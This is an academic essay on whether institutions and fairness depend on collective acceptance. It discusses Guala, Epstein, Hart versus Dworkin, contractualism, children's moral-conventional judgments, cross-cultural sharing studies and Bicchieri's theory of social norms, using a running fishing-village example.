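Francesco Guala thinks even this limited protection is too much. Guala (2010), in *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, rejected the idea that people could not possibly be wrong about certain features of their institutions. At that time he held that theories of collective intentionality, the shared attitudes Searle writes about, did not imply it. He later argued that theories based on collective acceptance do imply it, and that this is a reason to give them up. Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018), in *Understanding Institutions without Collective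 Acceptance?*, set out his argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Real kinds of thing do not depend for their existence on how people represent them.
2. Science can study only real kinds.
3. If collective acceptance makes institutions what they are, then institutions depend on how people represent them.
4. In that case, institutions are not real kinds and science cannot study them.

But economists do study money, so Guala concludes that collective acceptance does not make institutions what they are. Part of his worry is that if money were whatever people accepted as money, economists could apparently check a theory of money by examining their own beliefs, and no experiment could count against it.

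For Guala, what people do matters more than the conditions they would state. People use "issued by the central bank" as a sign that they can accept a note, but money itself consists of people accepting notes as payment and expecting others to do the same. Suppose everyone in a village says that the owner gets half the catch, but the crews always round up in his favour, so he gets 55 fish in every hundred. Everyone expects this, and nobody would accept 60. Guala could say that the rule is 55 and that the whole village misdescribes it. Thomasson might agree about the number, but she would say that the villagers accept 55 in practice and cannot be wrong about that.

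Mäkelä and colleagues reply that only the members of the group could be infallible, not the scientists who study them. They also distinguish a local institution from the general kind it belongs to. Americans have to be able to recognise dollars, but they may have very crude or mistaken ideas about what money is, which is what economists want to know. The villagers likewise know what counts as the owner's share on their beach, but they may be wrong about what sharing rules are in general or why fishing villages have them.

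Another of their replies uses one of Guala's own examples. He agrees that science can study "interactive" kinds, categories of people who change because of how others classify them. If a crew labels a deckhand lazy, he may get fewer days at sea and stop trying. Guala thinks this dependence is harmless because it is causal. But he defines harmful dependence as holding whenever one thing necessarily requires another, and a label can have no effect unless somebody thinks it applies. By that definition, interactive kinds and institutions are either both real or both unreal.

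This reply is weaker than the one about dollars, because Guala also has a narrower definition, under which dependence is harmful only when people's attitudes set the conditions for belonging to the kind. The crew's attitudes do that for the owner's share, but not for laziness. To answer the narrower definition, Mäkelä and colleagues have to return to their point that people set conditions only for their own local institution.

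Other philosophers question different parts of the argument. Mason (2020), in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, points out that people who think social kinds are unreal have to show both that these kinds depend on minds and that this dependence makes them unreal. According to *Entités institutionnelles et attitudes mentales*, a group needs to know only the rights and duties that go with an institution, and this knowledge is practical. On that view, the crew know enough if they know to leave the owner's half alone. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) attributes philosophers' neglect of vagueness in social life to the assumption that groups have infallible access to their own institutions.

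Thomasson accepts that groups have this protection but thinks it leaves social scientists plenty to discover. They seldom ask what makes something a dollar bill and are more likely to ask how the printing press affected religion in Europe, which nobody could answer by consulting what people accept.

### Grounds and anchors

The mistakes about the herring and the saint concern different parts of a social fact. In *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*, Brian Epstein distinguishes a social fact's grounds, which make it hold in a particular case, from its anchors, which set up the conditions for facts of that kind. The grounds for meat being kosher may include that it does not come from a pig and that the butcher slaughtered the animal in a certain way. If the clergy set up those conditions by decree, their decree is an anchor, and if God set them up, the anchor is God's decree, but the grounds are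 the same. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, similarly separates theories of how people construct the social world from theories of what they have constructed.

Suppose a crew has caught a hundred fish in a village where the owner gets half. The owner has received his share because he has fifty fish in his basket, and that fact is a ground. Fifty is the right number because the villagers accept the rule, and their acceptance is an anchor. People who miscount the fish are wrong about the grounds, while people who think a saint made the rule are wrong about the anchors but can still tell whether the owner has his share. Thomasson's argument protects only the conditions that link grounds and anchors, in this case that half is enough.

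Epstein also uses the distinction to explain an ambiguity that Guala noticed. If nobody had enacted the Geneva Convention, would Genghis Khan have been a war criminal? One could say yes, because his atrocities meet the standard whether or not anyone had written it down, or no, because the standard would not have existed without the Convention. On Epstein's account, people who say yes imagine a different history but keep the present conditions for being a war criminal, while people who say no change the conditions as well. Similarly, if the villagers had never accepted the half rule, an owner who took 60 fish would have taken too much by their present rule, but perhaps not by the rule they would have had instead. Epstein admits that other theories can explain the ambiguity too.

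Epstein does not think collective acceptance is the only anchor. In the United States, statutes, judges' interpretations and the written legal code all help to fix what counts as first-degree murder. If the village's rule has anchors like these, the villagers are less protected from error about it. Suppose a signed agreement in the harbour office sets the owner's share, and nobody has read it for years. Everyone thinks it says half, but it says 45 percent. A defender of Thomasson could answer that the agreement sets the share only because the villagers accept that it does. But then they accept "whatever the agreement says", and they are all wrong about the number. If the owner has taken half for long enough, it may no longer be clear that the villagers accept the agreement.

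### Two changes overnight

Ana works on one of the boats. Her welfare is how well her life is going for her. Suppose that overnight everyone else in the village goes from thinking she is doing well to thinking she is miserable, but they keep the new opinion to themselves. Ana's life and mind stay as they were, including what she thinks of her life. If the neighbours started treating her differently, for example by bringing her soup, her life would change.

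Only facts about the neighbours have changed. Someone trying to predict what they would say about Ana in private would need to know about the change. But if Ana was doing well yesterday, she is still doing well today, and her neighbours are mistaken.

Ana may, however, want her neighbours to think she is happy. If people are better off when their wishes come true, even without their knowing it, she may be slightly worse off because this wish failed, but the neighbours' belief that she is miserable would still not have made her miserable.

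Now suppose that the fish, the boats and the weather stay the same, but the sharing rule that everyone accepts changes. Yesterday the villagers treated half of the catch as the owner's. Today they treat two thirds as the owner's, and each knows that the others do too. If the owner took 60 fish out of a hundred and the crew took the other 40, the owner would have been taking too much yesterday, but the crew would be stealing today.

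So this time the norm in force has changed, along with people's rights and duties. That does not show that two thirds is just.

### Tracking a fact or settling it

The philosopher Crispin Wright takes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* the question of whether people's judgments track a fact or determine it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these actions because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them. A complete list of what the gods love would not settle the argument, since both men expect the same list.

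The neighbours' judgments about Ana, if they are good ones, track her welfare. The villagers settle the sharing rule by accepting it, but once they have a rule, their judgments about whether a particular crew followed it can only track the facts. Wright describes a similar realist view of language in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*. On this view, language is like a machine that people build by giving words their meanings, but "once built, it runs by itself", and the state of the world determines which sentences are true.

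Colour is a standard example of something that judgments might settle. People misjudge colours in bad light, so Wright counts only the judgment of an attentive person with normal eyesight, in the kind of light found outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Mark Johnston and Philip Pettit have offered related accounts under the name "response-dependence". In one of Johnston's versions, a thing has a response-dependent property if and only if it is disposed to produce a certain response in people under certain conditions. For Pettit, "red" refers to whichever property gives normal observers sensations of red in normal circumstances, and he leaves open what that property is.

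On accounts like these, a tomato that nobody has seen can be red because it would look red to a normal person in good light. A sharing rule, however, is in force only if people actually accept it. If everyone in the village would accept equal shares but nobody has ever proposed them, the rule is still that the owner gets half. This is why Hindriks puts money and similar things in a separate class, which he calls acceptance-dependent. They depend on how the members of a group actually respond, not on how a normal individual would respond.

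Because a change in people's minds is enough to change acceptance-dependent facts, Hindriks concludes that they are less objective than facts about colour. If people stopped seeing red things as red, he thinks they would have acquired a different concept, and the old concept would still apply to the same things. He also thinks that a whole community can be wrong about a colour if conditions are abnormal, but that it cannot be wrong about what its money is, provided that its members are right about one another's attitudes. This proviso matters because people often misjudge what their neighbours think.

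Wright also saw that trying to get a good judgment can change the fact. A chameleon sitting on green cloth in the dark may turn green when someone switches on the light to see what colour it is. Likewise, a visitor who calls the villagers together to ask about their sharing rule may lead them to agree on one when they had none before. Asking Ana how her life is going may cheer her up. But the question helps Ana only through its effect on her, whereas the villagers' agreement itself gives them a rule.

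*Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) discusses an argument by Johnston that suggests another way to tell the two cases apart. People often explain a judgment by the fact it is about. Ana's misery, for example, may explain why her neighbours think she is miserable. But if half is the owner's share only because the villagers accept it as such, the fact that it is the owner's share doesn't explain why they accept it. That fact may well explain why a newcomer believes the share is half.

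Ana's judgment may carry more weight than her neighbours', for example about whether she is in pain. But even if her welfare depended only on her mind, she might still be wrong about it. Thomasson notes that although mental states obviously depend on minds, many philosophers distinguish kinds of mental state by their causes and effects, and everyone could be wrong about those. Her point concerns the nature of these kinds, but people also seem able to misjudge their own particular states. Ana may not realise how lonely she has been until a friend comes to stay.

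The table compares the village's rule and Ana's welfare with the other facts about the village.

| Fact | Whose attitudes matter | What the attitudes are about | Who can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the catch is the owner's share | Enough of the villagers, or an authority they accept | The rule | Any one villager and all outsiders, but not the whole village about what it accepts as sufficient, if its members are right about one another |
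| The crew followed the rule on Tuesday | The villagers, but only because they accept the rule | The rule, not Tuesday's catch | Everyone, unless the rule makes somebody's ruling final |
| Inland families get smaller fish | The people who divide the catch | Inland families | Everyone |
| Most villagers privately prefer equal shares | The villagers | How to divide fish | Everyone |
| Ana's life is going well | Perhaps Ana; other people mainly through what they do to her | Her own life and what she cares about | Everyone else, and probably Ana |

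Fairness and welfare still affect each other. If the owner unfairly keeps some of Ana's fish, she is worse off because she has less to eat and may feel humiliated. But a storm that wrecked the boat would also leave her worse off, without anyone treating her unfairly. And if the owner secretly gave her some of the other deckhands' fish, she would be better off but the division would be less fair. If the whole village came to accept a smaller share for deckhands, the rule would change, but the villagers could all still be wrong about how much the change had hurt her.

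## Whether fairness depends on being accepted

The villagers make half of the catch the owner's share by accepting that it is. A deckhand who complains that half is too much recognizes that this is the rule but thinks the rule is unfair, and it is hard to see how everyone's acceptance of it could prove him wrong. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin argued for years about whether a group's practice can create a duty. Their argument helps to show how much of fairness people can create by accepting a rule.

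### Hart's practice theory

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart tried to explain how a rule differs from a habit. Kaplan (2021), in *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, sums up Hart's answer, the "practice theory", in two conditions. A group has a rule requiring something if

1. enough of its members regularly do it, and
2. enough of its members "accept" this pattern of behaviour, which means that they take it as a guide to their own conduct and as a standard for criticising other people's.

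The second condition separates a rule from a habit such as brushing one's teeth. In Kaplan's example, most people cross the street at a crosswalk, and many of them think crossing elsewhere is improper.

By these conditions, the village has a rule that the owner gets half, because crews regularly hand over half and complain when an owner takes more. An anthropologist could report this rule without accepting it herself. A deckhand who tells an owner "half, and no more" also refers to the rule, but he shows that he accepts it. As with Searle's kind of acceptance, he can do so without thinking the rule is good.

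The philosopher G. J. Warnock objected that the two conditions are not enough to make a rule. In the baseball version of his example, fielders move closer when a weak player is at bat, and everyone thinks a fielder who hangs back is playing badly, but no rule requires him to move. Two defenders of Hart, Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green, replied that there is such a rule, though it is not a rule of baseball. Even if they are right, the example shows that Hart's idea of criticism is broad enough to cover both a remark about bad play and a crew's complaint that the owner has cheated them.

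Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, argues that Hart never held the practice theory and only wanted to remind readers that following a rule differs from having a habit. But in a *Postscript* he wrote some thirty years after *The Concept of Law*, Hart referred to "my practice theory" and defended part of it.

### Hats, lies and babies' bonnets

Dworkin (1972), in *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, tested Hart's theory with the example of a congregation. Each man takes off his hat before entering church. If asked why, he cites "the rule", and the others criticise any man who forgets. According to the theory, these facts are enough to give the men a duty to take off their hats.

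Dworkin objected that a sociologist and a churchgoer mean different things when they say that men must not wear hats in church. The sociologist is reporting that members of the congregation believe they have this duty. The churchgoer is claiming that the duty exists, and he cites it, rather than other people's belief in it, as his reason for criticising a man who wears a hat.

The difference is clearest when hardly anyone agrees with the speaker. A vegetarian says that nobody has the right to kill animals for food, because it is always wrong to take life. She knows that her society has no such rule, and she objects to that. A defender of Hart might take her to mean that society ought to adopt the rule. Dworkin answered that she thinks people are already doing wrong, and that she would give this wrong as a reason to adopt the rule. Adams adds duties to future generations, which most people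 may be failing to meet, as another example.

Lying is a harder case for Hart, because it seems to meet all his conditions. People mostly avoid lying, say it is against the rules, and condemn liars. But they also think they would have a duty not to lie even if most other people lied. The churchgoers, by contrast, might agree that the duty to take off hats had lapsed if men everywhere started wearing them in church.

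Dworkin called the agreement about lying "concurrent morality" and the agreement about hats "conventional morality". They differ in whether people count the general agreement as an essential part of their grounds for the duty. This sense of "conventional" is looser than Lewis's, because the churchgoers need not be trying to coordinate with each other, and they need not think that another rule would have done just as well.

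Dworkin thought Hart's theory failed even for the rule about hats in church. Suppose half of the churchgoers think baby boys must have their bonnets off in church, and the other half disagree. Everyone knows what everyone else does and thinks, so no facts about the practice are left to discover. On Hart's theory, the congregation has a rule for grown men and no rule about babies. Yet each side thinks it is right about what the rule requires of babies, and they can't both be describing a rule that consists of what the congregation agrees on.

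One could say that the churchgoers agree on the words "men must take off their hats" but disagree about whether "men" includes babies. Dworkin replied that this gives too much weight to how they happen to word the rule. If they had usually said that only women may cover their heads, they would have behaved the same way, but their argument about wording would have been different.

The same thing could happen on the beach. Suppose a crew pulls up a crate of whisky in its net. Everyone understands how the village shares fish, but half the villagers think the owner is entitled to half of the bottles, and the other half think the sharing rule applies only to fish.

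Dworkin proposed that a practice helps to justify a rule but does not constitute it. Once the men of a congregation take their hats off, a man who keeps his on will offend people and disappoint their expectations, which are good reasons for saying that he has a duty to take it off. The duty may then be wider or narrower than the practice. A churchgoer who thinks that a hat in church is an insult may believe that parents can insult the church by leaving a bonnet on their baby, while someone who cares only about grown men's manners will not object to the bonnet. Similarly, a villager has a reason to give the owner half of the whisky if he thinks the owner gets half because he pays for the boat and the nets, but not if he thinks the rule is there to stop quarrels over fish.

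Sometimes a practice justifies nothing. When men customarily showed women certain formal courtesies, most people thought women had a right to them. But someone who found the courtesies insulting would have said men had no duty to show them, whatever other people thought.

In the *Postscript*, Hart conceded that his theory fits only conventional rules, which people accept partly because the group in general conforms to them, and he no longer thought it a sound explanation of morality. But he maintained that judges can agree on a general test for what counts as law and still disagree about what it requires in a particular case. This is a reasonable reply about the whisky if the villagers all accept that the owner gets half of "the catch" and are arguing about what counts as a catch. It works less well if they agree about the ordinary cases for different reasons, as Dworkin suspected of the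 churchgoers, and share no standard beyond those cases.

### Queues, tips, wages and caste

Dworkin did not apply his test to fairness norms in particular, and they turn out to fall on both sides of it.

A woman who has waited ten minutes for a bus thinks it unfair when a man who has just arrived gets on ahead of her. If she learned that nobody in the town queues, she would probably drop her complaint against him. She treats the practice of queuing as part of the reason he should have waited, so for her the duty to queue is conventional. She may still think the town ought to have queues, because people with walking sticks never get a seat when everyone pushes, and that complaint doesn't depend on whether anyone there queues already.

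Tipping looks conventional too. A customer who leaves no tip in an American restaurant treats the waiter badly, but the same customer would do nothing wrong in Japan, where people don't usually tip. Some Americans would say they tip because everyone does. Others would say that restaurants pay waiters less because they count on tips, so a customer who leaves nothing is keeping part of the waiter's pay. The second reason relies on the custom only indirectly. Its principle is that nobody should keep a worker's pay, and the custom explains why leaving no tip amounts to keeping it.

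The philosopher Nicholas Southwood would classify her judgment differently from Dworkin. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), he also separates moral from conventional judgments by the role social practices play in their grounds. But according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, he doesn't count a practice as part of those grounds if it only creates the conditions for a moral principle to apply. On his view, the customer who worries about the waiter's pay is making a moral judgment, whereas Dworkin's test classes her duty as conventional because she wouldn't have it if nobody tipped.

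Equal pay is more like lying. Suppose the village cannery pays women less than men for gutting the same number of fish. A woman who objects won't withdraw her objection when she hears that every cannery on the coast does the same, or that most people there think it's normal. She is more likely to conclude that the injustice is bigger than she thought. Custom may still affect what people count as equal work, such as whether mending nets is worth as much as gutting fish.

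Caste privilege is the most awkward case. Suppose high-caste families in a village draw water first from the well every morning, and everyone goes along with this and scolds anyone who doesn't. The village has a rule by Hart's conditions. One high-caste man defends it by saying "that's how we do things here". His brother says that the gods gave their family precedence, and that they would be entitled to it even if the whole village stopped honouring it. The first man treats the privilege as conventional, while his brother treats it the way most people treat the duty not to lie.

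So Dworkin's test sorts the reasons people give, and a person can pass it with a terrible reason. The brother may also be wrong about his own case. Perhaps only the village's practice gives his family the first turn. A defender of convention could likewise say that people who think the standard of equal pay is independent of any practice have misunderstood where it comes from. Dworkin's examples show that people claim more than "our group accepts this" when they call something wrong, but he would need a further argument to show that their claims are true.

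The well example also raises the question of whose acceptance counts. Marmor, in *Foundations of Institutional Reality*, says that when one group imposes an institution on another by force, the practice usually belongs to the group that imposes it. In a prison, for example, the attitudes that matter are those of the people who keep the inmates there, not those of the inmates. If the low-caste families wait their turn only because they fear a beating, "the village accepts the rule" may mean little more than that the high-caste families do. The frightened families also accept it in Searle's broad sense. That is enough to explain how the rule stays in force, but their acceptance would be odd evidence that the rule is fair to them.

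### Accepted, fair and acceptable

Someone who calls a division fair could be making any of three claims. The table shows how much each depends on a group's actual acceptance.

| Claim | What would make it true | What actual acceptance contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "This is accepted as fair here" | Enough members of the group treat the division as fair | Everything |
| "This is fair" | Philosophers disagree; for Dworkin, good reasons, which may include the local practice | Often a reason, but not enough by itself |
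| "This would be accepted under suitable conditions" | What people would agree to if, for example, nobody knew who would own the boat | Nothing directly, but it may be evidence if real conditions are close to the suitable ones |

For a division to be accepted as fair here, there must be slightly more than a norm in force. The deckhands might follow a rule and complain when someone breaks it, even though all of them openly call it unfair. But if the villagers treat half as the fair share, the fact that half is accepted as fair consists only in their treating it that way.

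Contractualists such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon explain fairness by what people would agree to, or could not reasonably reject, under suitable conditions. Rawls uses the original position, and Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, given how it would affect everyone. Neither test depends on what the villagers accepted last spring. If a single family owns all the boats, the deckhands may accept two thirds for the owner because they have no other work and would otherwise go hungry. In the original position, where nobody knows who will own the boats, the same people might have refused that split, and they might have agreed to a rule that nobody in the real village has ever thought of.

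A hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone in the way a real one does. The deckhands haven't made a promise just because they would have made it in other circumstances. A contractualist uses the imaginary agreement to work out which rules people have good reason to accept. Critics may then object, as in Euthyphro's problem about the gods, that those reasons make the rule fair and that the agreement of reasonable people adds nothing.

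Actual acceptance can still play a part in the contractualist's answer. Suppose the villagers, not knowing who would own the boat, would agree to any division that gave each side at least 40 fish out of a hundred. They would also see that crews need one rule to avoid quarrelling, so they would agree to follow whichever rule within those limits their village already had. In a village with the half rule, an owner who took 55 fish would be acting unfairly. Along the coast, where the custom is 55 for the owner, he would be taking his fair share. But if a third village accepted a rule that gave the owner 80, its acceptance would not make the rule fair, because the crew would get only 20.

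In this example, acceptance determines which division within a range is fair, but something else sets the range. This fits Dworkin's idea that a practice helps to justify a rule, and it explains why the deckhand's complaint about an owner who takes 55 can be about both local custom and fairness. An AI system that learned only what each village accepts would be right about the first two villages and wrong about the third, and nothing in its record of landings would mark the third as different.

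Defenders of convention answer that a rule can exist even if it is unjust. Hart said in the *Postscript* that a society may plainly have wicked rules, such as one that keeps people of a certain colour out of parks and off beaches. He took Dworkin to claim that a rule exists only if there are good moral grounds for following it, and he thought this far too strong. Hart added that people need not even believe there are such grounds. They may follow a rule out of respect for tradition or a wish to belong, while half knowing that it is wrong. Marmor similarly says that people have racist and sexist practices although there are no good reasons to have them, and that philosophers can explain what a practice consists of without justifying it.

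Hart is right that people need to be able to say "this is the rule here, and it is unjust". If a theory denied that unjust rules exist, it would leave a reformer with nothing to abolish. But calling a rule unjust already distinguishes the rule from what is fair, so Hart's answer defends a theory of which norms are in force and does not settle what makes something fair.

A bolder defender of convention could say that "fair" is always short for "fair by some group's norms". A low-caste woman who called the order at the well unfair would then be appealing to another group's norms, or perhaps to something else her own village accepts, such as that hard workers deserve to drink first. If her village accepted nothing of the kind, she could only recommend a change. She would probably say, like Dworkin's vegetarian, that this isn't what she means. The defender can reply that she does mean something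 more, but that there is nothing more for her to be right about. Dworkin's cases don't refute this reply, but they do show that it implies many people's beliefs about fairness are false, rather than just describing those beliefs.

### What children treat as a convention

Psychologists have studied the difference between moral and conventional rules through children's judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces this work to Elliot Turiel in the 1970s. He and his colleagues told children about someone who, for example, hit another child or wore pyjamas to school. They then asked whether this was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if a teacher or another authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or time. If a child thought it wrong in all these circumstances, the researchers counted the judgment as moral. By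 the age of four, most children judged hitting differently from wearing pyjamas to school.

Turiel thought that moral judgments are about harm, justice and rights, so he expected people to judge unfairness the way they judge hitting. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) tested this with 62 four-year-olds in the United States. Each child watched short videos of harm, such as hitting or hair-pulling; breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school; and unfairness, such as one child taking more chalk than another. The children rated each act on a nine-point scale from "very, very nice" to "very, very bad".

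The children rated harm as the most serious, and unfairness as about as serious as the breaches of convention. For 32 of the children, the video first explained that both characters had done the same amount of work to bring the chalk outside. The researchers expected this to make the unequal division seem worse, but it made almost no difference. The estimated average rating for unfairness was 6.91 with the extra information and 6.89 without it, with 9 being the worst possible rating.

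The researchers also showed each child pictures of the four unfair acts and asked whether they belonged with the harmful acts or with the breaches of convention. Of the 62 children, 28 put them with the harmful acts, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

The researchers also asked the other 30 children, who had not heard about the work, whether the acts they had called bad would be okay if the teacher said so. The children said no in 68% of cases for unfairness, 70% for harm and 64% for breaches of convention. These figures are too close to show a difference even between harm and breaches of convention, so they can't show which of the two unfairness resembles.

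The question is also a poor substitute for Dworkin's test because a teacher's permission is one person's decision, and a child might think the teacher has no right to allow something the class objects to. To find out whether children's judgments rest partly on general agreement, researchers would have to ask them about a class where everyone, including the child who got less chalk, thought taking more was fine.

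Older children separate unfairness from conventions more clearly. In earlier work that Yucel and colleagues describe, six- and eight-year-olds thought unfairness was worse than breaking a convention but not as bad as harm. Most six-year-olds grouped unfairness with harm, but eight-year-olds showed no consistent pattern. Adults also rated unfairness as less serious than harm, and in a separate study they saw fairness as more like convention than harm. Both children and adults judged unfairness more severely when researchers pointed out how it hurt the child who lost out.

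These results suggest that people don't automatically see unfairness as a kind of harm. They are weaker evidence about whether people think fairness depends on agreement, because how serious an act is differs from what makes it wrong. A small lie is less serious than wearing a swimsuit to a funeral, yet most people would say that only the swimsuit is wrong because of a custom. The stakes in the videos were also low. The character who took too much chalk always left some for the other child, and a four-year-old might feel differently about losing all of it.

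Research outside the West has challenged Turiel's account. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues compared people in Chicago with Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India. The Indians thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, and their answers suggested that they saw this as a moral matter. The Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel's group replied that the Indians believed fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. On this interpretation, the Indians and Americans agreed that causing harm is wrong but disagreed about whether a widow causes harm by eating fish.

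The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tried to rule out this reply by asking people directly whether anyone was hurt by acts such as eating the family dog after a car had killed it. People in Recife, a poor city in Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences, and social class made a bigger difference than the city did. But Haidt did not ask about authority the way Turiel did. More recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues followed Turiel's questions more closely and found that people gave "moral" answers about many acts they themselves called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that whether Turiel's definition of morality holds across cultures remains unclear.

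### How sharing differs between societies

Studies of sharing give better evidence about what different groups accept. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2019), House, Kanngiesser and colleagues tested 255 adults and 833 children in eight societies, from the Hadza foragers of Tanzania to city dwellers in Berlin and Phoenix. Each person could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an anonymous peer. About half of the American adults shared, compared with about a fifth of the Hadza and of the Shuar.

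Before choosing, the adults watched a video in which a local person said that both options were okay. Afterwards, adults in seven of the societies watched two more videos. In one, the speaker said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, and in the other, the speaker said the opposite. The researchers asked each adult which video was "more correct".

Adults who called the generous video more correct were more likely to have shared (coefficient 1.61). Adults were also more likely to share if people in their society generally favoured the generous video, even after the statistical model accounted for their own opinion (coefficient 0.46, 95% interval 0.08 to 0.93). The sizes of the two coefficients are not directly comparable, because the first is for one person's yes-or-no answer and the second is for a rate across a whole society.

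We would expect the second result if people follow a local norm as well as their own views. But it comes from only seven societies, which differ in many other ways. Because the adults judged the videos after choosing, some may have picked the video that made their own choice look good. House and colleagues acknowledge that "more correct" could mean what a person thinks right for themselves or what they think right for others. They did not ask people what their neighbours believed, so the study doesn't measure normative expectations. They left this question out partly because people in some societies are less used to discussing other people's thoughts.

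In six of the societies, the researchers showed each child one of the three videos before the child chose. The speaker never made a choice, so the children had nothing to copy. Compared with children who heard that both options were okay, those who heard that sharing was right shared more often, and those who heard that it was wrong shared less often. The effect became reliable at around age six or seven in four of the six societies, but it was present by age four in Berlin and Phoenix. From about age eight, children's choices also began to resemble those of the adults around them.

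The researchers suggest that younger children in Berlin and Phoenix may simply have learned to do what adults tell them. But older children can pick up a norm without instructions. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) gave 99 children from the Boston area, aged nine to eleven, a slideshow tour of an invented neighbourhood. Some saw residents cleaning up graffiti and others saw them spraying it. Nobody in the slides gave anything to anyone, yet the more considerate a child thought the residents were, the more the child gave to someone who supposedly lived there. When the children later had a chance to help the experimenters, the norms of their own neighbourhoods better predicted what they did.

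Two groups can keep different sharing norms even when they live side by side. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) is a study of two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers live with Bandongo fisher-farmers. Among the BaYaka, anyone who has food is obliged to share it, and anyone may ask for some. The Bandongo treat food as the family's private property. They share it with particular relatives, and families otherwise barter, sell and keep track of debts. When a BaYaka man hunts with a Bandongo neighbour's shotgun, under another set of rules he receives the animal's head, tail and guts and a gift agreed in advance.

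So a man who keeps a basket of fish for his own household is selfish by BaYaka norms but behaving normally by Bandongo ones. Both groups might still agree that fairness ultimately requires people to protect each other from hunger, and apply that idea to different circumstances. The BaYaka keep little food in reserve, so a family that finds nothing today depends on its neighbours, while a Bandongo family can eat what it has stored. As with the babies' bonnets, people who share a practice can also disagree about what it requires. The villagers argue about whether particular shares are fair, and they take some of these disputes to council meetings.

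None of these studies can settle what fairness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that psychologists sometimes show that a judgment is a moral one and then write as though they had shown that it is true. If people treat a fairness rule as conventional, it would be just as much of a mistake to conclude that their agreement makes it fair. In House and colleagues' study, more children kept both rewards when speakers said that sharing was wrong, but few people would say that this made keeping both fair.

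Suppose a survey found that every adult in the world thought a division was fair if the people involved accepted it. Concluding that acceptance does make divisions fair would require assuming that people can't all be wrong about this. Thomasson's argument supports that assumption for the owner's share but not for gold. The dispute is over whether "fair" works like "owner's share" or like "gold", and people might answer the survey the same way in either case.

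## Which attitudes make up a norm

Philosophers disagree about whether a village has a norm if most of its members think its rule is unfair but believe that the others approve of it. Some think a norm consists in what people themselves think everyone ought to do, and others in what people expect their neighbours to do and think.

### A village of a hundred people

Suppose 100 adults live in the village, and by custom a boat's owner takes half of its catch.

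- Thirty of them privately endorse the owner's half. The other 70 think everyone on the boat should get an equal share.
- The average villager thinks that 65 of the 100 endorse the owner's half.
- Ninety follow the rule when they divide a catch.
- Eighty would follow it only while they expected other people to follow it and approve of it.

These groups overlap. Only ten people break the rule, so at least 60 of the 70 who want equal shares follow it even though they reject the division, and at least 70 of the 80 conditional followers are following it now. At least ten other people follow it whether or not their neighbours follow it and approve of it. Some of them may be boat owners, who would take half in any case.

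### Bicchieri's definition

Bicchieri defines social norms in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Her definition covers "mixed-motive" situations, in which everyone can gain if they all keep to a rule but each person is tempted to break it. A rule for such a situation is a social norm in a population if enough people in that population

1. know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this kind, and
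2. prefer to follow it in those situations on condition that
   - they believe that enough of the population follows it, and
   - they believe that enough of the population expects them to follow it. (Some people must also believe that these others want them to follow it and may reward or punish them.)

An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. People follow a norm if enough of them have both expectations and therefore prefer to keep to the rule. A norm can exist even when people don't follow it, because they may lack one or both of these expectations.

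The preference has to be conditional because otherwise the rule would be a habit, like brushing one's teeth, or a personal conviction.

Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, give a formula for preferences that take a norm into account. In simplified form, a person's utility is *π* − *kL*, where *π* is what the person gets, *L* is the largest loss that breaking the norm causes anyone else, and *k* is how much the person cares about the norm. Suppose an owner and a deckhand have landed 100 fish, the norm is to split them equally, and the owner could keep 60 without the deckhand noticing. Keeping half gives the owner a utility of 50. Keeping 60 gives him 60 − 10*k*, because the deckhand loses ten fish, so he keeps only half if *k* is greater than 1. But in a later version of the model, the norm term drops out if he doesn't expect others to follow any rule,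 and he then keeps 60 however large *k* is.

Some economists instead explain sharing by a fixed dislike of unequal results. Bicchieri and Sontuoso point out that this fixed dislike can explain why people divide things equally, but not why someone would share only if others did.

By the 2006 definition, the owner's half is a social norm in the village if the villagers know the rule and 80 conditional followers are enough. The villagers also follow the norm. At least 70 of the 80 keep to the rule, so they must expect others to follow it and approve, since they would not keep to it otherwise.

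The definition also requires a temptation to cheat. Nobody gains by breaking the rule in the fish game described earlier, so Bicchieri would call that rule a convention. But real owners can hide fish, which makes the sharing rule a social norm.

Equal shares could be a second social norm in the same village, because enough people may know it as a rule for dividing fish and be willing to follow it if they expected others to follow it and to want them to follow it too. Bicchieri accepts a similar result for pavements, where "walk on the left" and "walk on the right" can both exist as norms of a simpler kind. The norm in force is therefore closer to what she would call a norm that people follow.

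Bicchieri had cases like this village in mind. She describes Muslim women who dislike wearing a veil and don't think anyone should wear one, but each believes the others think she should. Each may take the other women's veils as a sign of deep religious conviction. Bicchieri regards the rule that keeps them all veiled as a social norm.

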